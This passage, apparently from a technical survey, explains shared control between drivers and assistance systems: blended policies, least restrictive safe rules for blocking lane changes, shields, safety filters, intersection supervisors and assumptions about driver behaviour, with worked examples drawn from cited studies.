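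Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, give a more efficient method for the same problem. People first steer the wheelchair in a simulation. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's preferences from their behaviour, turns the recorded commands into a policy π_D. The algorithm then solves

minimise max |π_D(*a* | *s*) − π_DA(*a* | *s*)|, subject to a success probability of at least 0.7,

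where the maximum runs over all states and actions. It finds the answer by repeatedly halving an interval. It first tests whether some policy within 0.5 of the human's meets the specification. If so, it tries 0.25, and if not, 0.75. For any fixed limit, the constraints are linear in the expected number of times that each action occurs in each state, so a standard solver can check them. Ten rounds locate the smallest sufficient deviation to within about 0.001.

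The assistant's policy comes last, by solving the blending formula backwards:

π_A = (π_DA − *w*π_D) / (1 − *w*).

This works only if the driver's weight is low enough. Suppose the specification allows a lane change in (1, −1) with probability at most 0.1. At a weight of 0.3, the driver alone contributes 0.24, so the assistant would need a probability of −0.2, which is impossible. The driver's weight would have to be at most 0.125. The same difficulty arises in a small example from Jansen and colleagues, where the human chooses the riskier of two actions half the time in each of two states and the specification requires that probability to fall to about 0.29. Even if the assistant never chooses the riskier action, the human's weight can be at most 0.582.

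In their wheelchair study, five people steered on an 8-by-8 grid, and the detailed results are for one of them. This participant's policy reached the exit safely with probability 0.546, the assistant's with 0.906 and the blend with 0.747. The blend met the specification but still failed about one time in four, which would be far too often for a lane change.

Cubuktepe and colleagues compared their method with the older one on a grid of the same size, starting from the same 0.546. The largest deviation from the human's policy was 0.03 with the new method and 0.15 with the old. In a second case study, where a drone patrolled several regions while avoiding enemy aircraft, the largest deviations were 0.038 and 0.418, but the new method took 749 seconds and the old one 481. Stricter requirements increased the deviation, which rose to 0.598 when the drone had to succeed with probability 0.9 and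 reach the next region within 20 time steps on average. All these guarantees assume that the person follows the inferred policy and does not adapt to the assistance.

Minimising the largest deviation may also be wrong for a car. It favours slight corrections in many states over a strong correction in a few, whereas blind spot intervention does nothing most of the time and then acts forcefully. In (1, −1), a complete block deviates by 0.8 from the policy of the first driver in the table and the blend by only 0.56, but the block is safer and the driver may rarely encounter it. Cubuktepe and colleagues mention an alternative measure based on how often each action occurs, which allows larger corrections in states the driver seldom reaches.

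### Proposal, evaluation and execution

Shekhar and colleagues' framework of October 2026 separates the proposed action, its evaluation and the executed outcome, whereas a blended policy does not show which action each party preferred. Each party first takes an interaction-level action, such as advising, requesting authorisation, authorising or staying passive. Together, the two parties' choices form a joint action, which refers to a candidate action such as crossing a bridge.

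The evaluation depends on a context with two parts. The autonomy level specifies how the parties divide control and authority, and the attention level specifies how much attention is available for judging the proposal. An interpretation function

*I*: (joint action, context) → σ or ⊥

then selects the kind of evaluation, σ, or returns ⊥ if the joint action is invalid in that context. Shekhar and colleagues give five examples of σ. The human may act alone, or the robot may. The robot may advise a human who then carries out either the advice or an action of their own. It may ask for authorisation and carry out the action itself if the human agrees. If the interaction breaks down, for instance because attention is too low, a recovery policy chooses the action. Each σ has its own mechanism for arriving at an executed action, and the next state depends on that action.

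In the lane model, the driver would propose "change". The interpretation function selects "check first" if the assistant is on and "carry out" if it is off. The check accepts or rejects the proposal according to *g*, and after a rejection the executed action is "keep". The check has to be separate from the interpretation function, because that function depends on the joint action and the context but not on the positions of the cars. Under Euro NCAP's rule, an assistant may ease off for an attentive driver, but not if another car is overtaking. The model would therefore include the driver's attention in the context and the overtaking car in the evaluation mechanism.

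The result is still a Markov decision process if the state includes the context. The present state and the joint action determine σ, and the probability of each executed action *e* depends only on the same two things. The probability of the next state is therefore

P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ P(*e* | *s*, *a*) T(*s′* | *s*, *e*),

where *a* is the joint action, T gives the effect of the executed action and the sum runs over all *e*. Nothing earlier in the run matters. But the sum also averages over acceptance and rejection, so the process does not record which of them occurred. To explain a blocked lane change afterwards, the modeller would have to add the result of the evaluation to the state.

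Their navigation example has three bridges, and the human and the robot value them differently.

| Bridge | Immediate reward, human | Immediate reward, robot | Later reward | Probability of later reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −15 | −40 | 150 | 0.99 |
| 3 | −15 | 20 | 112 | 0.9 |

The human discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.2 and the robot by a factor of 0.99. Acting alone, the human takes bridge 1, with a value of 16.6, and the robot takes bridge 3, with a value of about 120. If the robot advises bridge 2, Shekhar and colleagues put the value at 132 if the human accepts and 16.6 if not. Advice is therefore better than letting the robot act alone if the human accepts with a probability of at least about 0.90. They assume a probability of 0.95 for an attentive human and 0.2 for an inattentive one, so the expected value of advice is about 126 for the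 attentive human and 40 for the inattentive one.

The threshold depends heavily on how rewards are valued. The value of 132 combines the human's immediate reward with the robot's weighting of future rewards, while the 120 uses the robot's reward. With the human's rewards and the factor 0.99 throughout, bridge 3 is worth about 85 and the threshold falls to about 0.57. By the human's own standards, bridge 2 is worth only 14.7, less than bridge 1, so it is unclear why an attentive human would accept the advice 95% of the time. Shekhar and colleagues call the valuation illustrative, and it does not show that advice is better than autonomy in general.

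They also placed the bridges in a grid of 8 by 9 cells and varied attention over five levels. In the cell above bridge 2, the probability that the human accepts advice to cross rises from 0.469 at the lowest attention level to 0.856 at the highest. The best advice there is to go left at the three lowest attention levels and to cross at the two highest. The planner thus adapts its advice to how likely the human is to follow it and how reliably the human can carry it out.

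An evaluation mechanism can also be a logical rule. In November 2026, Scaraggi and colleagues proposed a framework that combines neural networks with explicit rules, one of which is

Turn(*X*, *Y*) :– Direction(*X*) ∧ Road(*Y*) ∧ Free(*X*, *Y*).

The rule is meant to permit a turn only if no vehicle or obstacle is approaching in that direction. Strictly, the symbol ":–" means "if", and the "only if" comes from the logic programming convention that whatever cannot be derived is false. The rule does not specify what happens to a forbidden turn, so a designer could remove it, block it or assign it a cost. In the example, the rule constrains the automated driving system, but it could equally be used to evaluate a human driver's proposal. The example is conceptual and includes no experiment.

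### Is the gain only in representation?

Shekhar and colleagues correctly claim that their framework adds no expressive power, since models can be translated in both directions. Averaging over the executed actions turns any of their models into an ordinary transition table with the same probabilities, and any ordinary table becomes a proposal model if a single evaluation mechanism accepts everything. With the same rewards and discounting, a planner finds the same best policy in either version.

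The translation into a table loses information, however. Suppose that on an icy road, 45% of attempted lane changes succeed. The assistant might permit 50% of them and the tyres grip 90% of the time, or it might permit 90% and the tyres grip 50% of the time. The table contains 0.45 in both cases. With new tyres that always grip, the success rate would be 50% in the first case and 90% in the second, but the table doesn't show which case applies. An ordinary model can avoid this problem by including the executed action as a variable, as the diagram in *Discovering Agents* does. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that a suitably factored Markov decision process would do the same job as their model, but the modeller would have to think of the factorisation.

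The framework saves more work when more cases share an evaluation mechanism. Two driver actions, two assistant actions and four contexts (assistant on or off, driver attentive or distracted) make 16 combinations. If they all use one of two mechanisms, a designer who improves a mechanism has to edit it only once. If every combination needs its own mechanism, the framework saves no work. Shekhar and colleagues leave measuring the saving to future work.

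## Which of the driver's actions must be blocked to prevent a collision?

An assistant that blocks every lane change prevents every lane-change collision, but it also prevents overtaking. A designer therefore wants the fewest blocks that still rule out a crash. A short calculation is enough to find them in a finite model such as the lane model. The result holds however the driver chooses, provided that a block always works and the driver cannot override it.

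### Working backwards from the crash

The calculation starts with the set of crash states, *U*₀. Each round adds the states from which the assistant might enter the set in the next step whatever it does:

*U*ₖ₊₁ = *U*ₖ ∪ {*s* : for every *b* there are permitted *d* and *m* with τ(*s*, (*d*, *b*, *m*)) ∈ *U*ₖ}.

So *U*₁ adds the states in which the assistant cannot rule out a crash in the next step, *U*₂ adds those in which it cannot rule out a crash within two steps, and so on. The calculation stops when a round adds no states, because no later round could add any. Every earlier round adds at least one state, so the lane model, which has ten states, needs at most ten rounds. The remaining states form the safe set.

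In the lane model, *U*₀ contains only (2, 0), and the calculation stops after the first round because that round adds no states. From any state in lane 1, the assistant can block to keep the car in lane 1, where this model has no crashes. If both cars are in lane 2, the model does not allow the other car to move to *g* = 0, so the driver can safely stay in the lane or leave it. The safe set therefore consists of all nine non-crash states.

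A safe state can still lead to a crash. For example, (1, 0) is in the safe set, although a lane change from there may end in a crash. That state is safe only because the assistant has an action that prevents the crash, and the assistant must use it.

### The least restrictive safe rule

The assistant blocks any action after which a permitted move by the traffic could take the car out of the safe set, and allows all other actions. Under this rule the car never leaves the safe set, so it never crashes.

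The rule is also the least restrictive safe rule, because any safe rule must block at least the actions that this one blocks. If a rule allowed one of those actions, the traffic could then bring about a state outside the safe set, from which some run ends in a crash whatever the assistant does.

To prevent a collision, a blind spot assistant must block a lane change from lane 1 when *g* = −1, 0 or 1. At 0 the other car is alongside, and at −1 and 1 it may draw level during the manoeuvre. At −2 and 2 it is too far away to draw level within one step, so the assistant leaves "change" open. It blocks nothing in lane 2. The more obvious rule, which blocks only at *g* = 0, leaves "change" open in four of the five lane-1 states and fails in two of them, (1, −1) and (1, 1).

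Many of the blocked actions would not have caused a collision. With the invented probabilities used earlier, the other car gains in only 20% of steps, so 80% of lane changes from (1, −1) would have been safe. The rule is still the least restrictive one, because the assistant must choose before it can observe the other car's move.

How much the assistant has to block depends on what the other car may do.

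| Assumption about the other car | Assistant must block at | "Change" stays open in |
|---|---|---|
| It always holds its position | *g* = 0 | 4 of 5 lane-1 states |
| It may gain but never drops back | *g* = −1, 0 | 3 of 5 |
| It may gain or drop back, but never hits a car already in lane 2 | *g* = −1, 0, 1 | 2 of 5 |
| It may do anything | every *g* | 0 of 5 |

The obvious rule is therefore correct if the other car holds its position. A designer who argues for it over the safe rule is making a claim about how other cars behave in traffic, which could be tested with measurements on the road.

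In the last row, the other car may also run into the driver's car in lane 2. The first round of the calculation adds (2, −1) and (2, 1) to the unsafe states, because the driver may stay in lane 2 while the other car draws level. The second round adds (2, −2) and (2, 2), because the other car can move from these to the states added in the first round. Only the five lane-1 states remain safe, so the assistant must never let the driver enter lane 2. Any usable rule therefore has to assume, to some extent, that other drivers will avoid collisions.

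### A stopped vehicle ahead

If there is also a stopped vehicle in lane 1, *h* steps ahead of the driver's car, the state becomes (ℓ, *g*, *h*), and *h* falls by 1 in each step. The driver's car can still crash in lane 2, and it now also crashes if it is in lane 1 when *h* = 0.

An assistant that can block only lane changes cannot guarantee safety from any state in lane 1. At *h* = 1 the driver may keep the lane and hit the vehicle, and neither "allow" nor "block" prevents that. The first round of the calculation therefore adds every lane-1 state with *h* = 1, the second adds those with *h* = 2, and so on without end. A real driver would probably brake, but the guarantee must also cover drivers who don't.

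Suppose instead that the assistant can remove either action, "change" or "keep", and so can make the car change lanes. At *h* = 1 it has to remove "keep", and the change is safe only from *g* = −2 or 2. Waiting is also unsafe when the stopped vehicle is further away, because the other car may come closer in the next step and then stay close until *h* runs out. The safe lane-1 states are therefore those with *g* = −2 or 2, and in each of them the assistant must make the car change lanes immediately, even if the stopped vehicle is 50 steps ahead. It must then keep the car in lane 2 until the stopped vehicle is behind it. In every step until then, the driver has exactly one action left, so removing the other action amounts to a command.

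Suppose the assistant can also brake, which holds *h* constant for one step while the other car moves as before. It can then avoid a crash forever by braking and blocking in every step, so every non-crash state with *h* of at least 1 is safe, wherever the other car is. The least restrictive rule brakes only at *h* = 1. As long as *h* is 2 or more, the driver has the same choices as without the stopped vehicle. The driver has more freedom when the assistant can brake, because the assistant can wait until *h* = 1 to respond to the stopped vehicle.

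A real car needs more than one step to stop, so the condition on *h* becomes a stopping distance that depends on speed. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves that a car controlled by a neural network never hits another car in the same lane. KeYmaera X is a program for proofs about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The theorem excludes starting states in which a crash is unavoidable. If the controlled car is behind, it must start far enough back that braking, its fallback action, would stop it in time.

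### Disabling events and forcing them

Control engineers have studied the same problem since the 1980s, when Ramadge and Wonham introduced supervisory control theory. The theory describes a system by the sequences of events that can occur in it (Reniers and Cai, 2024, *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*). In the lane model, the car's move into the next lane is controllable, meaning the supervisor can disable it, while the other car's moves are uncontrollable.

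A set of permitted sequences is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. If two sets are controllable, so is their union, because adding an uncontrollable event to a sequence from either set gives another sequence in that set. The union of all the crash-free controllable sets is therefore the largest such set. The supervisor that enforces it is the least restrictive, and in the lane model it blocks at *g* = −1, 0 and 1.

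In this theory, the supervisor only determines which events may occur and leaves the choice among them to the system. An assistant that can only disable lane changes therefore cannot prevent a collision with a stopped vehicle ahead, because disabling events does not stop a moving car.

Reniers and Cai add forcible events, which a supervisor can trigger to pre-empt other events. An event can be forcible, controllable, both or neither. A pedestrian can force the event "cross the street" by hurrying when a car approaches slowly, and can disable it by staying on the kerb when the car is fast. The landing of a plane can be forced but not prevented for ever. For a car near a stopped vehicle, braking is the useful forcible event. Reniers and Cai therefore relax the condition on the permitted set, so that an uncontrollable event may lead out of it provided that some forcible event can pre-empt it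 and lead to safety. They prove that a least restrictive supervisor still exists and give an algorithm to compute it.

This result fails if the supervisor cannot observe every event. Tong and Cai proved this in July 2026, in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, for supervisors that can force events but not disable them. A supervisor has to make the same decision after any two sequences of events that it cannot tell apart. Suppose an assistant can steer the car past an obstacle on the left or the right, but has no sensor that reports which way the car went. After passing on the right it must brake immediately, while after passing on the left the driver may brake or coast. One safe rule is to always steer left and then leave the driver alone. Another is to allow either side but always brake afterwards. The first rule allows coasting and the second allows passing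 on the right, but a rule that allowed both would be unsafe because the assistant would not know when it had to brake. The designer has to choose between the rules, and the mathematics does not determine which freedom matters more to the driver.

### Shields and safety filters

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the least restrictive safe rule is called a shield. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes its construction as a game between the program and its environment. The safe set is the "winning region", and in each state the shield gives the program a list of every action that is sure to stay inside it. Krasowski and colleagues' masking and replacement, described earlier, are two ways of applying such a shield.

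Software can now automate most of the work of deciding which actions to block. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that uses a model to calculate the risk of each action in each state, then gives the learning program a list of permitted actions at each step. This restriction is called a shield. In one test, a program had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. Without a shield, it learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. With a shield, it earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. A second test used a shield that assumed an adversary would make the worst possible moves, as the safe rule in the lane model assumes of the other car.

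A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to disaster, however improbable. If the other car gains from (1, −1) only one time in a million, the shield still blocks the lane change. A shield could instead tolerate a small probability of a crash. However, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no such shield can be both safe and maximally permissive, which means never interfering with a policy that already meets the safety requirement.

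Their counterexample is easy to restate for driving. Suppose the requirement is a crash probability of at most 1% per trip. Each trip leads to one of two junctions, A or B, with equal probability, and a hasty lane change at either junction crashes with probability 2%. A driver who is hasty at only one junction has a risk of 1% and meets the requirement, but a driver who is hasty at both has a risk of 2% and does not. At junction A, the assistant cannot observe what the driver would have done at B. If it allows hasty changes at both junctions, it is unsafe for the driver who is hasty at both. If it blocks them at either junction, it interferes with a driver who is hasty only there and meets the requirement.

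Heck and colleagues therefore offer weaker shields. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about what the program would do elsewhere, and in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best. In the experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weak. They also build shields step by step from recorded histories. These shields are safe and considerably more permissive, but can require a very large number of histories.

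For continuous speeds and positions, engineers use safety filters, which replace the set *U*ₖ with a number for each state. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety value *V*(*x*) = min{margin(*x*), max *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*))}, where the margin is negative once the car has failed, *f* gives the next state and the maximum runs over all control inputs *u*. The safe set contains the states with *V* of at least 0. The computation needed to find *V* on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate it for a racing simulator, which gives up the strict guarantee. They compared two filters, each used by 29 drivers, and a group of 25 drivers without a filter. The least restrictive filter did nothing until the car reached the boundary of the safe set, then took over completely. The other limited how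 fast the car could approach the boundary and changed the driver's input as little as that limit allowed. This smoother filter intervened for 30.3% of the driving time, against 19.7% for the least restrictive one, but its average correction was about 40% smaller and its drivers felt more in control than those using the least restrictive one.

### Overriding drivers at intersections

Del Vecchio and colleagues have tested the approach on real cars. Hafner, Cunningham and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperative Collision Avoidance at Intersections*, equipped two Lexus IS 250 cars with radio links and computers that could operate the brake and throttle but not the steering. The paper's "capture set" contains all combinations of positions and speeds from which a collision may follow whatever the computers do, so it is the complement of the safe set. The drivers had full control until the cars reached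 the boundary of the capture set, and regained control when the danger had passed.

Finding the capture set normally means considering every possible sequence of inputs, but with two cars on crossing paths, only two need checking. If car 1 goes first, the best the computers can do is apply full throttle to car 1 and full braking to car 2. If car 2 goes first, the inputs are reversed. More throttle never leaves a car further back, and more braking never takes it further forward, so if both extremes may end in a collision, everything in between may as well. The capture set is therefore the overlap of two sets, each found by following one fixed pair of inputs. The work grows only in proportion to the number of state variables, and the cars' computers could do it while the cars are moving.

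In 15 trials, a driver merged without checking for traffic, and the computers accelerated the merging car and braked the other. In one of these, the merging car arrived at 6 metres per second and the other at about 14, and the other car entered the intersection just after the merging car had left it. In another 13 trials, the merging driver misjudged the other car's speed, and the computers braked the merging car and accelerated the other. None of the 28 trials ended in a collision. That alone is modest evidence, since a system that failed one time in ten would still get through 28 trials without a collision about 5% of the time. The proof is the main support for the system, and the trials mostly test whether the proof's assumptions hold for real cars.

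An assistant that accelerates a car towards an intersection against its driver's wishes does much more than block the driver's actions. Hafner and colleagues note that designers can rule out this acceleration and permit only braking, but the capture set then becomes larger and the computers have to intervene more cautiously. As with the stopped vehicle, an assistant that has fewer ways to act must intervene sooner.

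*Development and experimental validation of a semi-autonomous cooperative active safety system* (Verma and Del Vecchio, 2011) reports an experiment with model cars about 37 centimetres long on a small roundabout. Eight people each steered one car and tried to make it collide with an autonomous one. The autonomous car could control only its own speed, and it used a learned model of human braking and acceleration to avoid collisions. In 97 attempts, the cars entered the capture set three times and collided once. Verma and Del Vecchio attribute these failures to delays in the wireless network, which their theory had ignored. The full-size system of 2013 accounted for delays, the longest of which was 0.4 seconds.

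With more cars, the difficulty is deciding the order in which they cross. Three cars can cross in 6 orders, and ten cars in about 3.6 million. In *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles*, Ahn, Rizzi and colleagues (2016) treat the intersection like a machine that can process one job at a time. Cars that the supervisor cannot control reserve the intersection for certain periods, and the supervisor must schedule the others around them. It overrides the drivers only if their current actions would leave no workable schedule. An exact version of the supervisor intervenes only when strictly necessary, but its computing time can grow very rapidly with the number of cars. A faster version runs in polynomial time and has a known limit on its error, but because its solution is approximate, it may override drivers who could safely have continued.

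Computing time is not an obstacle for small numbers of cars. In simulations that included three cars whose paths crossed at three points, the supervisor in *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling* (2015) needed less than 4 milliseconds per step in the worst case. More realistic vehicle dynamics make the scheduling problem nonlinear and much harder. *Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (2016) replaces that problem with two simpler ones, which give lower and upper bounds on the answer.

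### Any number of cars on a motorway

A motorway may have hundreds of cars, far too many for a table of joint states. Hilscher, Linker and colleagues (2011), in *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres*, reason about space instead. Each car reserves a stretch of its lane that includes its braking distance. Traffic is safe if no two reservations overlap.

To change lanes, a car first claims a stretch of the next lane as long as the one it has reserved in its own, much as a driver signals. If the claim overlaps another car's claim or reservation, the car withdraws it and stays in its lane. Otherwise, the car turns the claim into a reservation, moves across while holding both reservations, and then gives up the old one. If a human were driving, withdrawing the claim would mean blocking the driver's lane change.

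The proof covers every possible step. It assumes that the traffic is safe at the start and that every car has a distance controller, which keeps its reservation clear of the others when time passes or a car accelerates. Claiming or withdrawing cannot make reservations overlap. Turning a claim into a reservation could, but a car does this only if its claim overlaps nothing. So no sequence of steps can make two reservations overlap. Because the argument involves only two cars at a time, it holds for any number of them.

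Hilscher and colleagues' proof depends on the assumption about distance controllers, just as the lane model depends on the rule that the other car may not hit a car already in lane 2. Without that rule, the driver could never leave lane 1. Hilscher and colleagues also assume that every car on the road has their lane-change controller, a condition that no real motorway will meet for a long time.

The first controller has access to the braking distances of the cars around it. The second has access only to their lengths, so it may underestimate the room needed by a fast car approaching from behind. A car preparing to change lanes therefore requests a helper, which must be behind it in the target lane and not changing lanes itself. The helper checks that its own reservation doesn't overlap the claim and keeps other cars from entering the gap. If no car answers in time, the requesting car may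 change lanes only if its sensors detect no possible helper in the target lane. Their range must be at least the braking distance of the fastest car with the weakest brakes.

Later work has extended the logic used in the proof. *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (2015) adds lengths and movement, and shows that no program can decide the truth of every statement in the extended logic, although people can still construct valid proofs in it. None of the safety rules so far guarantees progress. In the lane model, the other car may stay alongside forever, so the driver never reaches lane 2. *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL* (2018) addresses this gap. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) presents a newer logic for road traffic together with model checking, in which a program searches the model for violations.

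Software can also find some of the conditions that such proofs need. In a lane-change example in *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025), a program took 0.12 seconds to derive from the model that the gap required before a lane change must be at least the safe following distance. A person could have guessed this condition, but the method is useful when the answer is less obvious.

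### Sensor errors and false blocks

The safe rule in the lane model assumes that the assistant has the exact value of *g*. Suppose its sensor can be wrong by one position in either direction. To remain safe, the assistant must block whenever any position compatible with the reading requires a block. A reading of 2 could mean that the other car is at 1, and a reading of −2 could mean that it is at −1, so with only five positions the assistant has to block at every reading.

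A longer stretch of road gives the driver back some freedom. If *g* runs from −4 to 4, the assistant has to block lane changes at five of the nine readings, −2 to 2, whereas with a perfect sensor it would have to block at only three. The extra blocks stop drivers who could have changed lanes safely. For example, if the other car is at 2 and the sensor is equally likely to read 1, 2 or 3, the assistant blocks two out of three safe lane changes.

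Hafner and colleagues measured on a test track how much further cars stay from a collision when the software allows for uncertainty. Their computers work with a set of possible positions and speeds, and intervene as soon as part of that set would make a collision unavoidable. In trials with the same prediction settings, the cars' positions stayed an average of 3 metres from the collision region when the software treated its information as perfect, and 5.9 metres when it allowed for errors. With shorter prediction steps, the averages were 0.9 and 1.7 metres. Allowing for uncertainty thus roughly doubled the margin, although some of these averages come from only four trials.

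All such guarantees require a limit on the error. Ahn and colleagues, for instance, assume that every measurement is within a known distance of the true value. If a sensor misses a motorcycle completely, the error has no useful limit, and the assistant would have to block every lane change to guarantee safety.

An assistant that remembers earlier readings can make fewer false blocks without any loss of safety. Suppose that, on the longer road, the sensor reads 4 and then, one step later, 2. The first reading means that the other car was at 3 or 4, so it is now at 2, 3 or 4. From the second reading alone, the car could be at 1, 2 or 3, and the assistant would have to block the lane change. Together, the two readings leave only 2 and 3, so the assistant can allow it. This requires a larger calculation, because the assistant has to keep track of ranges of positions, and nine positions form 45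 different ranges.

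## What should the model assume about the driver's behaviour?

The rule that blocks lane changes at *g* = −1, 0 and 1 works whatever the driver does, so a designer can defend it without knowing anything about drivers. The designer has to assume something about the driver if the assistant must block less often, or if it can only warn or advise, because warnings and advice prevent nothing unless the driver responds to them. The assumption determines what kind of guarantee is possible.

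### One rule under four assumptions

The simpler rule, which blocks a lane change only when the other car is alongside, allows one in the state (1, −1). If the driver may do anything, this rule fails, as shown earlier, because the driver can change lanes just as the other car gains, and it fails no matter how rarely this happens.

The model might instead assume that the driver behaves like a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of internal states and gives a fixed response to each input in each of them. If the machine never changes lanes at *g* = −1, no lane change can cause a crash there, so the rule passes at that value of *g*. If the machine represents an impatient driver, who changes lanes at *g* = −1 after two steps with the other car alongside, a crash is possible and the rule fails. Either result is certain only for drivers who behave as the machine does.

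If the driver acts with known probabilities, the result is a single crash probability. Suppose that at each step the driver tries to change lanes with probability 0.2 and the other car draws level with probability 0.1 (earlier examples used 0.2), independently of each other. The crash risk is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per step, or about 18% over ten such steps. Without independence, the same two probabilities are compatible with any risk per step from 0 to 0.1. For example, the risk is above 0.02 if the other driver tends to close the gap on seeing the indicator.

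A rational driver compares the consequences of each action, given what the assistant will do. With the losses used earlier, 1 for each lost second and 10,000 for a collision, a lane change at *g* = −1 has an expected collision loss of 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, so this driver waits and the risk is zero. But a driver who wrongly believes that the assistant blocks every dangerous lane change expects no collision loss from trying. That driver tries in every step and crashes with probability 0.1, five times the risk of the driver who acts at random. A guarantee based on rationality therefore also needs an assumption about what the driver knows.

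### The case for expecting anything

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that an AI system should maintain safety for any conceivable human behaviour, because it is always uncertain about a person's internal state and therefore about what the person will do next. Their argument covers chatbots as well as cars. They express the assumption about behaviour as a set of actions that the human might take in each situation. The designer can include every possible action or exclude some, such as knowingly harmful ones.

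Their safety filter has three parts: a fallback policy that aims only to avoid failure, a monitor that checks whether the fallback could still maintain safety after the system's proposed action, and an intervention scheme that replaces the action if the check fails. They state a theorem that the system never reaches a failure if the monitor rates the starting state as safe under the fallback and the human stays within the assumed set of actions. This holds for any policy the system uses for its ordinary task.

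In the lane model, the ordinary policy could be to allow everything and the fallback to block everything. At *g* = −1, "allow" fails the check if the driver might change lanes, so the filter replaces it with "block". At the same *g*, "allow" passes if the designer has excluded "change" for a driver who has just looked at the other car.

One objection is that such a filter blocks too much. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that rigidly assuming the worst has often made automation too cautious, even in ordinary interactions. The safe rule also blocks many lane changes that would be harmless.

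However, that drawback comes from pessimism about the other car, and pessimism about the driver has no drawback here. Suppose a designer establishes that a certain driver never changes lanes at *g* = −1, and removes the block in that state. The driver gains no freedom, because the block never stopped them from doing anything. The block affects only drivers who try to change lanes in that state, and those drivers need it.

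Assuming the worst about the driver can lead to unnecessary interventions when the assistant has to act before it can detect what the driver does. Suppose a driver approaches a stopped vehicle and intends to steer around it at the last moment. If the assistant needs 30 metres to stop the car, it has to brake before it can detect whether the driver will steer. It will therefore brake for every such driver, including those skilful enough to avoid the vehicle. The designer could reduce this unnecessary braking by assuming a narrower range of driver actions, but would need evidence that drivers stay within that range.

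A block can also be worth having even if it seldom prevents a collision, as the earlier comparison of lost seconds and collisions showed. The objection is therefore strongest where the feared behaviour is very rare or the intervention is unpleasant. Designers can make interventions less unpleasant. In the racing simulator study described earlier, Oh and colleagues found that their smoother filter improved safety and drivers' satisfaction compared with no assistance.

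Another advantage of using a set of possible actions instead of probabilities is that nobody has to estimate how likely each action is. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that the set can therefore include the behaviour of unusual people, whom a model of typical behaviour would neglect. They concede that if the filter's parts are learned approximations, the strict guarantee becomes a statistical one, and extremely rare disasters remain possible.

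### Learning a finite machine from a simulated driver

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) uses a finite machine to represent a driver who follows another car in a single lane, so the example concerns only following distance. The driver is a simulation built in ACT-R, a framework for modelling how people perceive, remember, decide and act. In each cycle of about 50 milliseconds, ACT-R selects a rule, such as "read" or "decide".

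The simulated driver controls only the acceleration, and bases it on the time headway *thw*, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. With a gap of 30 metres at 20 metres per second, the headway is 1.5 seconds. The acceleration changes by

Δ*a* = *k*₁ Δ*thw* + *k*₂ (*thw* − *thw*_follow) Δ*t*.

The first term makes the driver ease off when the headway shrinks. The second pulls the headway towards the value the driver wants, *thw*_follow.

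Automata learning turns this simulation into a small state machine. A learning program feeds sequences of headway levels to the simulated driver and records the responses in a table. It treats two sequences as leading to the same internal state if the driver responds identically to everything the program tries afterwards. Once the table is complete and consistent, the program builds a machine from it and compares the machine with the simulation on random sequences. If their responses to a sequence differ, the program adds that sequence to the table and revises the machine. Hajnorouzi and colleagues use the L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987.

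The impatient driver in the lane model illustrates what this method can find and miss. If the inputs are the five values of *g*, the program has to try 0, 0, −1 to see the lane change, and a random sequence of three inputs does so one time in 125. After that, the program can distinguish a driver who has waited for two steps from one who has waited for one. If the driver's patience ran out only after 20 steps, random tests would almost never reveal it, and a designer might wrongly conclude that the simpler rule was safe. Records of ordinary driving have a similar weakness, since they may not include rare and dangerous situations. Hajnorouzi and colleagues chose active learning because it can be used to search for such situations.

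With four headway levels, the resulting machine has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and level. Each response consists of an acceleration and the rules that led to it. The machine is deterministic, so it cannot represent a driver who brakes nine times out of ten and is distracted the tenth time.

The assistant measures the headway and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. It predicts both one or two steps ahead and compares the predictions with thresholds to select one of three modes. Hajnorouzi and colleagues give 1.5 seconds of headway and 2 seconds to collision as example thresholds.

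| Mode | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Neither quantity is below its warning threshold | The car applies the driver's chosen acceleration |
| Advisory | At least one is below its warning threshold, but neither is below its minimum | The assistant gives a hint, and the driver reassesses the headway |
| Intervention | At least one is below its minimum | The assistant overrides the driver and keeps the acceleration between −3 and −1, so the car brakes |

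The situation is modelled as a game between the assistant and everything it does not control: the learned driver, the car ahead and errors in the measured headway. UPPAAL, a program that analyses models with timing, searches for a strategy that keeps the driver's car behind the car ahead until the driver's car reaches its destination. The strategy it found uses the three modes in the table and depends only on the present state. In one recorded step, the simulated driver chooses an acceleration of 2 with the other car 15 units ahead, and the assistant changes it to −1.

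The strategy does not guarantee that the car reaches its destination, because a car that never arrives still satisfies the condition as long as it stays behind the car ahead. The published simulation extract does not quite match the strategy. In two nominal-mode steps, the driver chooses accelerations of −2 and 0 but the car applies 1, perhaps because the columns refer to slightly different moments.

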